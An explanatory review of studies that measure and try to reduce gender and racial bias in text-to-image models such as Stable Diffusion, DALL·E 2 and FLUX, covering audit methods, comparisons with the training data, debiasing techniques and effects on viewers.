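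The word "portrait" may also skew the images toward men. Seshadri and colleagues found that "a portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly images of men, while "a photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly images of women. Luccioni and colleagues used "photo portrait" throughout, so part of the shift they measured could come from that phrase rather than the occupations.

Labeling is a less likely explanation for the most extreme results. Bianchi and colleagues used CLIP labels with no option for unclear cases, which could make a lopsided set of pictures appear uniform. But Naik and Nushi paid three people to label each image from Stable Diffusion v1, kept the majority answer, and still found that almost all the nurses and housekeepers were women.

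### Image search as a comparison

Naik and Nushi also compared generated images for 43 jobs with BLS figures for 2022 and with earlier researchers' counts from Google image search in 2020. They used the first 50 usable images per job from Stable Diffusion v1 and DALL·E 2.

Naik and Nushi cite an earlier study of image search, which found that results for an occupation with 50% women in the workforce would show about 45% women on average. A follow-up found women still underrepresented in 2020. Naik and Nushi call the generators a step back from image search. The share of women was within five points of the workforce figure in only seven of the 43 jobs for Stable Diffusion, and in eight for DALL·E 2. The *Stable Bias* clusters suggest the same for Stable Diffusion v1.4, which underrepresented women by about 15 points in the most balanced fifth of jobs, compared with about five in the earlier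 search study.

The share of women in v1's pictures nevertheless correlated strongly with their share of the workforce, at 0.87 (0.84 for DALL·E 2). This is compatible with the poor match because a correlation shows only that jobs with more women in reality tend to have more women in the pictures. It stays high even if the model exaggerates every difference. If the model doubled every job's distance from an even split, for example, the correlation would be a perfect 1.

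The match was much weaker for race. The correlation for the share of Black workers was 0.51 for Stable Diffusion and 0.30 for DALL·E 2. Stable Diffusion generated no Black people for 37% of the occupations, yet it overrepresented them among childcare workers by 48 percentage points.

With Naik and Nushi's simplest prompt, which asked for just a person, Stable Diffusion v1 produced women in 66% of 50 images. If that holds up in a larger sample, the shortage of women in its pictures of workers would have to come from the job titles or the wording around them, rather than from a general tendency to produce men.

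### The conflict over DALL·E 2

Stable Diffusion looks worse or better than its main competitor, DALL·E 2, depending on the study. Bianchi and colleagues wrote, without giving counts, that DALL·E 2's pictures of workers showed a range of skin tones and of masculine and feminine features, and they credited OpenAI's measures against bias.

Luccioni and colleagues found DALL·E 2 less diverse than Stable Diffusion v1.4 and v2. Their preprint measured diversity as entropy, which is zero when every image falls into one cluster and highest when the images are spread evenly over all of them. With 12 clusters, the images of occupations scored 2.30 for v1.4, 1.86 for v2 and 1.36 for DALL·E 2. All three scored about 3.4 when prompts named a gender and an ethnicity, so DALL·E 2 could draw varied people but mostly did so only when asked. More than 97% of its images of chief executives fell into a single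 cluster associated with white men. Naik and Nushi also found little variety in DALL·E 2's images, which showed no Black people in 72% of the occupations.

Undisclosed changes to prompts could explain the conflict. OpenAI announced in July 2022 that it had added a technique to make DALL·E 2's pictures of people more diverse. Luccioni and colleagues report that many observers suspected the system of quietly inserting words such as "woman" or "Black" into users' prompts. Luccioni and colleagues used DALL·E 2 through its API, which lets programs send requests directly, as did Naik and Nushi. Bianchi and colleagues say their examples came from the first page of results, which suggests that they used the website. If OpenAI altered prompts on the website but not in the API, both findings would be correct.

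That is a guess, and none of the three studies tested it by sending the same prompts both ways on the same day. Luccioni and colleagues say they could not rule out hidden prompt changes, or even confirm that they were using the same model from one day to the next. The ranking of v1.4 above v2 is more reliable, because anyone can download both and repeat the test. The claim that Stable Diffusion is more diverse than DALL·E 2 holds for the API when it was tested, but may not hold for the website.

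### The training images as the benchmark

Workforce comparisons cannot show whether a skew comes from the training data or from how the model uses them. Seshadri and colleagues tried to separate the two by comparing images from v1.4 and v1.5 with LAION training images for 62 occupations. For each occupation, they generated 500 images from each of four prompts and sampled 500 training images whose captions mentioned the occupation. They used CLIP to label the gender of people in both sets and kept only images with a single face and a confident label. Some of CLIP's errors will affect both sets equally and cancel out, which is an advantage over workforce comparisons.

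In this first comparison, v1.4 amplified the skew by an average of 12.57 points, excluding occupations where the skew changed direction. This was odd, because a model is trained to fit its data. Seshadri and colleagues suspected that they were comparing unlike things.

The prompts never mentioned gender, but 59.5% of the training captions did. People tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Among training images of mechanics, 68% of the captions for women indicated gender, compared with 30% for men. Many of the women in the sample therefore came with captions like "young female mechanic", and a user who types only "mechanic" is not asking for those images. Some words also have different meanings in the captions than in the generated images. In LAION, a "president" may run a basketball team or a local business association, while v1.4 depicted a head of state, often an American one.

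The researchers made the captions more like the prompts in two ways. They dropped captions that indicated gender and used a language model to select the 500 captions closest to each prompt in wording and meaning. Finally, they used the original captions as prompts for v1.4.

| Comparison for v1.4 | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Random captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Those captions without gender indicators | 8.66 |
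| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Most similar captions without gender indicators | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure understates the model's amplification of bias. Most of those captions state a gender, and v1.4 drew the stated gender 98.4% of the time, which leaves almost no room for amplification. For captions that don't state a gender, the amplification was 2.05 points. That is still small, but it is the fairer estimate of how much v1.4 amplifies bias when a prompt reads like its training text.

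However, users don't write prompts like that, and for short prompts the remaining exaggeration depended on the wording. After both adjustments, it was 1.11 points for "a photo of the face of" a worker, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but 8.72 points for "a portrait photo of" one. The cause of the remaining exaggeration can't be determined from the study, but CLIP's text encoder and the guidance setting could each contribute.

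These results are good evidence that v1.4 mostly copies gender skews from comparable training images, and that studies comparing its output with every training caption that mentions a job will overstate how much skew the model adds. Someone who asks for an engineer still gets pictures of mostly men whether the skew came from the captions or the network, and Seshadri and colleagues note that merely preserving the bias in the data may be undesirable too. The study does not cover race, nationality or poverty, so it cannot explain why v1.4 drew a hut when the prompt asked for an African man's mansion.

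Seshadri and colleagues think developers might reduce amplification by rewriting training captions to resemble the prompts people type, since differences between the two may be part of the cause. They did not train a model to test this.

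## Attempts to reduce the bias, and how later versions compare

Stability AI responded to Bloomberg's analysis by saying that all models reflect the biases in their training data, and that releasing models openly helps others fix those biases. It also planned models trained on data from particular countries. Canva, a design platform that offers Stable Diffusion, promised a "de-biased" version. None of the studies below tested a country-specific model or Canva's version, so they don't show whether either plan worked. The argument for open release has more support, because outside researchers used v1.5's public weights to develop their own remedies.

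### Steering the model as it draws

Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Diffusion*, left v1.5's weights alone and added a term, γ, to the guidance calculation at each step:

ε̂ = ε̂(no prompt) + s · [ε̂(prompt) − ε̂(no prompt)] + γ

Everything before γ is ordinary guidance. The new term pushes the picture toward one extra description and away from another, such as toward "female person" and away from "male person". The program picks the direction at random for each picture. If both directions are equally likely, about half the pictures should show women, whatever v1.5 would have drawn by itself. These odds set the fairness target, which is the distribution the method aims for in its outputs. A user who wants 70% women sets the odds to 70/30.

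The researchers generated 250 images for each of about 150 occupations and labeled gender with a classifier, FairFace. The median share of women moved to within four percentage points of an even split, both for jobs that were mostly female in the training images and for those that were mostly male. Individual jobs still varied, partly by chance. Even if the steering worked on every image, nearly one job in five would fall outside that range in a sample of 250. Other misses had specific causes. "Dishwasher", for example, was hard to steer because the word also names a machine.

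The pictures otherwise kept their composition, and the method needs no training. However, someone has to list in advance which prompts need steering, and instructions for non-binary people gave unreliable results. Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge that a user could also set the odds to make the skew worse. They still preferred steering to cleaning up the training data, because cleaning would require a separate dataset and model for each definition of fairness.

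### Fine-tuning toward a target

In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) changed the model itself so that the remedy would also work for occupations nobody had listed beforehand. They mainly retrained v1.5's text encoder, which the original developers had kept frozen.

In each round of training, the model generates a batch of images for one prompt, and a classifier estimates the probability that each face is, say, a woman's. The program then draws one label per image from the target distribution and assigns the labels so that the faces need to change as little as possible in total. Averaging over many such draws shows how often each face would receive each label. The most frequent label, yᵢ, becomes the target for face xᵢ, and its frequency, cᵢ, measures how clear that choice is. The loss to minimize is

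L = (1/N) Σᵢ [cᵢ ≥ C] · H(yᵢ, h(xᵢ))

where N is the number of images and h(xᵢ) is the classifier's estimate. H is the cross-entropy, which is large when the estimate disagrees with the target label. The bracket equals 1 if cᵢ reaches the threshold C and 0 otherwise, so unclear cases drop out.

Suppose that 4 of 24 generated engineers look like women and the target is an even split. With the researchers' gender threshold of 0.8, the program labels the ten most feminine faces "woman", which covers the four women and six of the men. It labels the ten most masculine faces "man" and ignores the four in the middle. Training therefore pushes the faces of the six men labeled "woman" to change. Two further losses penalize unnecessary changes to the picture and unrealistic faces.

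Training on this loss failed at first because the exact gradient through all the denoising steps became huge and erratic. The researchers got it to work by treating the input to each step as fixed, which ignores how one step affects the next.

The researchers trained on 1,000 occupations and tested on 50 others. They measured gender bias as the gap between the shares of men and women, averaged over the jobs. When they targeted gender and race together, this gap fell from 0.67 to 0.16, which means the larger gender group's average share fell from about 84% to 58%. The equivalent measure for race, averaged over all pairs of four groups, fell from 0.42 to 0.09.

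Correcting one attribute did not correct the others. When the researchers targeted race alone, gender bias rose slightly, from 0.67 to 0.74. When they targeted gender and race, the share of people aged about 40 or over fell from 20.2% to 14.7%. Adding a 25% target for that age group brought the share to 24.8%. The improvement was smaller for freely worded prompts. On 40 captions from LAION, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting.", racial bias fell only from 0.39 to 0.30.

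The race result also combines white, Middle Eastern and Latino faces. Shen and colleagues merged them into one group with a target of 25% because the classifiers had trouble telling them apart, so a model could meet that target without depicting any Latino people. Retraining the denoising network instead of the text encoder sometimes taught it to exploit the classifier's errors, producing faces that the classifier labeled as one gender and a human viewer would see as the other.

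Neither method deals with the default in objects and places. Shen and colleagues give the example of the prompt "appetizing food", which may produce mostly Western dishes. SCoFT, another fine-tuning method, addresses this kind of cultural content. It trains Stable Diffusion on small sets of pictures that people from the cultures concerned selected, and pushes the model away from its own stereotyped outputs.

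### Who chooses the target

Both methods can be set to produce almost any distribution, but neither determines which one is fair. Friedrich and colleagues mention an even split, a match to the workforce of the user's country, and deliberate over-representation to draw attention to discrimination, but recommend none of them. *FairGen* (2025), which presents another method for controlling the distribution, calls the definition of a fair one "out of scope".

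An even gender split would make half of all generated nurses men, although men hold about 13% of US nursing jobs. A target based on the workforce would keep most generated nurses female and would need updating as the workforce changed. It also could not be applied to prompts such as "a beautiful person" or "a criminal", which don't name an occupation.

A target can also be wrong for a particular prompt. In February 2024, Google suspended image generation in its Gemini chatbot after it had produced images of dark-skinned German soldiers from 1943. *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones* cites this incident. A prompt for such a soldier may not mention race, but the historical setting largely determines the answer. A system that diversifies every prompt with no stated race will sometimes make this mistake, so it also needs a way to determine when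 the context leaves an attribute open.

Later systems can still default strongly to showing white people. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) gave four neutral prompts, such as "a person, photorealistic", to the January 2026 versions of Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. More than 96% of the 3,200 images showed people classified as white. Google's model showed women more often, while OpenAI's showed more men.

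### Four versions of Stable Diffusion

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, compared v1.5 and v2.1 with two later models, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. They generated 100 images for each of 20 occupations with each model, using five prompt wordings, and labeled them with the program DeepFace.

| Version | Men (%) | Average distance from an even split, by job (points) | Women's share minus US workforce share (points) | White (%) |
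|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1.5 | 77.0 | 28.9 | −27.1 | 56.7 |
| v2.1 | 77.3 | 31.5 | −27.6 | 57.1 |
| SDXL | 81.0 | 32.5 | −31.2 | 60.7 |
| 3 Medium | 70.1 | 29.1 | −20.4 | 62.0 |

Stable Diffusion 3 Medium generated the fewest men overall, but the average job was no closer to an even split between men and women than in v1.5. It generated more women as teachers and social workers, but 98% of its pilots were men, up from 80–88% in the earlier versions. The share of white people rose slightly.

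Gupta and Brown call the difference between SDXL's images and the workforce an "amplification gap", but for some jobs the model reverses the workforce's skew. Women are 92% of US hair stylists but only 31% of the hair stylists in SDXL's images.

The absolute percentages may also be inaccurate. DeepFace labeled 35% of v1.5's nurses as men, whereas earlier audits of v1, including one with human labelers, found almost none. Different prompts may explain part of the gap, but DeepFace may also be mistaking women for men. One of the researchers checked 50 images and agreed with DeepFace on 48, but that sample is too small to rule out such errors. If the errors are similar for every version, the ranking is more reliable than the percentages. SDXL may still have been at a disadvantage, because Gupta and Brown ran it at 512 by 512 pixels instead of its default 1,024 by 1,024.

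### Skin tone and stigma

The stigma study cited above compared v1.5, v2.1 and SDXL on 93 stigmatized identities, including illnesses, disabilities, religions and poverty. The researchers generated 50 images per identity and measured skin lightness on a scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white). They asked for a neutral background and daylight in every prompt, which reduces the lighting problem in Bloomberg's method.

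Average lightness fell from 66.6 in v1.5 to 57.4 in SDXL for the stigmatized identities, and from 66.8 to 58.3 for "a person" with no stigma. The researchers read the first drop as a growing association between stigma and darker skin, but most of it has nothing to do with stigma, since the pictures with no stigma darkened almost as much. This darkening also weakens the earlier versions' default to light skin.

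The evidence is much stronger for certain identities. Compared with a person with no description, people described as working class or poor were about 6 points darker in v1.5 and 20 points darker in SDXL. This result comes from a single prompt, but it matches the link between poverty and dark skin that Bianchi and colleagues reported for v1-4. Pictures of Black people also darkened, from 45.9 in v2.1 to 32.7 in SDXL.

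SDXL's skin tones were also more uniform. The researchers used a measure of perceived color difference on which two skin tones less than 5 apart are hard to distinguish. For "a person", the average difference from the prompt's typical skin tone fell from 8.0 in v1.5 to 4.8 in SDXL, and the figures for stigmatized identities were similar. *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones* is therefore better evidence that skin tones became less varied in general than that they did so only for stigmatized groups.

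### FLUX and prompts in German

Rombach, Esser and other original developers of Stable Diffusion founded Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX family of image models. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (Porikli and Porikli, 2025) compared the company's Flux-1 model with Stable Diffusion v1.5 on 160 topics, using people to label the images.

Flux-1 drew white people far more often than v1.5 did. They made up 96% of the people in high-income roles and 88% of those in low-income roles, up from 70% and 43%. The gap between the two kinds of job shrank from 27 points to 8, so the racial stereotype became weaker, but only because Flux-1 defaulted to white people for nearly every job. An audit based only on differences between jobs would therefore show an improvement.

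Some associations remained. "A terrorist" was shown as Middle Eastern in 98% of v1.5's images and 67% of Flux-1's, according to the study's tables, although its text puts both figures above 90%. For flattering descriptions of places, such as "a beautiful town", both models drew Western settings about 99% of the time, compared with about 62% in Google image search.

*BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) tested FLUX.1-dev, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and three other models on 151 occupations in English and German. With English prompts, a classifier labeled 68% of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's faces and 87% of FLUX.1-dev's as white. With German prompts, the shares rose to 97% and 94%. The original model card had warned that prompts in other languages give worse results, but not that they might strengthen the white default. A German prompt does not specify a white person, though it may reasonably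 suggest a German setting. The classifier had only four categories (white, Black, Asian and Indian), so it may have counted some Latino or Middle Eastern faces as white.

The results for gender were less uniform. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium generated mostly men in both languages, while FLUX.1-dev generated slightly more women than men overall. Porikli and Porikli, by contrast, found that 98% of the people Flux-1 generated in high-income roles were men, which suggests that the choice of jobs strongly affects the result. Klassert and colleagues found no amplification compared with German employment figures, but those figures covered broad sectors that only roughly matched the occupations they tested.

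### Asking for diversity in the prompt

The simplest remedy is to ask for diversity in the prompt. Bianchi and colleagues found that v1-4 often ignored prompts that contradicted a stereotype, while some newer models respond to them too strongly. Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, gave five models a neutral prompt for each of five jobs and then a version that asked for diversity.

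SDXL Turbo, a faster variant of SDXL, produced only white nurses and teachers from the neutral prompts. Adding the request for diversity made all the nurses Black and all the teachers Asian, and changed the athletes from all men to all women. FLUX.1-dev's output changed less, and not always in the intended direction. The share of chief executives shown as white fell from 100% to 60%, but the share shown as female also fell, from 56% to 33%.

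There were only ten images for each model, job and type of prompt, so the smaller changes could be chance, but a switch from all white to all Black is too large to be chance. It probably happens because diversity is a property of a set of images and the model generates each image separately, so the same request made ten times can produce the same "diverse" nurse ten times. Fair Diffusion avoids this by changing the instruction from one image to the next.

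### Debiasing SDXL

AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, applied the same principle to SDXL. They first generated 10,000 images of "a person" with the original model. Their classifier labeled 47% of the people as white, 33% as Black and 3% as Asian, and 65% as men. In a sample of faces from LAION-5B, 63% were white and half were women, so these images had a smaller share of white people and a larger share of men than the sample.

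The researchers then used SDXL to make pictures of people in 21 professions for each combination of six races and two genders. They fine-tuned a separate set of weights on the pictures for each of the 12 combinations. When a user asks for a picture, the program picks one of the 12 sets at random, with odds that match the target mix of race and gender. With equal odds, the results came close to an even split for both gender and race, including for professions and attributes that were not used in training. Pictures for the prompt "a terrorist" also became more racially balanced.

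A model can show each group equally often and still make the people within a group look alike. SDXL drew nearly all Middle Eastern men with beards, brown skin and traditional clothes. AlDahoul and colleagues compared the faces within each group and found that white faces varied most and Middle Eastern faces least. The 12 sets of weights were trained on SDXL's own pictures, so they could easily reproduce this uniformity. To reduce it, the researchers fine-tuned another version on real photographs from Flickr. The average similarity between Middle Eastern faces fell from 0.61 to 0.41, on a measure where 1 means identical.

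### Effects on viewers

AlDahoul and colleagues also ran four preregistered experiments with US participants to test whether such pictures change people's beliefs. Participants looked at six pictures and then estimated a percentage, such as how many US chefs are white after seeing six chefs. The other experiments asked about the share of men in a profession, of Middle Eastern men with beards, and of Middle Eastern women with head coverings. Some participants saw uniform sets from the original SDXL, such as six white chefs, and others saw varied sets from the modified versions. A comparison group of 135 people answered each question without seeing any pictures.

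Varied pictures lowered the estimates in all four experiments. Uniform pictures raised them in three, but had no significant effect on estimates of how many people in a profession are white. Telling participants that the pictures came from an AI rather than an artist made no significant difference, which suggests that a label alone would not protect viewers.

A lower estimate, which the researchers describe as less bias, is not always more accurate. If most US chefs are white, a set with one white chef in six could make people's estimates less accurate. Participants answered immediately after seeing the pictures, so the experiments do not show how long the effect lasts or whether it changes how people treat others. The sets were also deliberately extreme, whereas someone browsing ordinary SDXL pictures would usually see a mixture.
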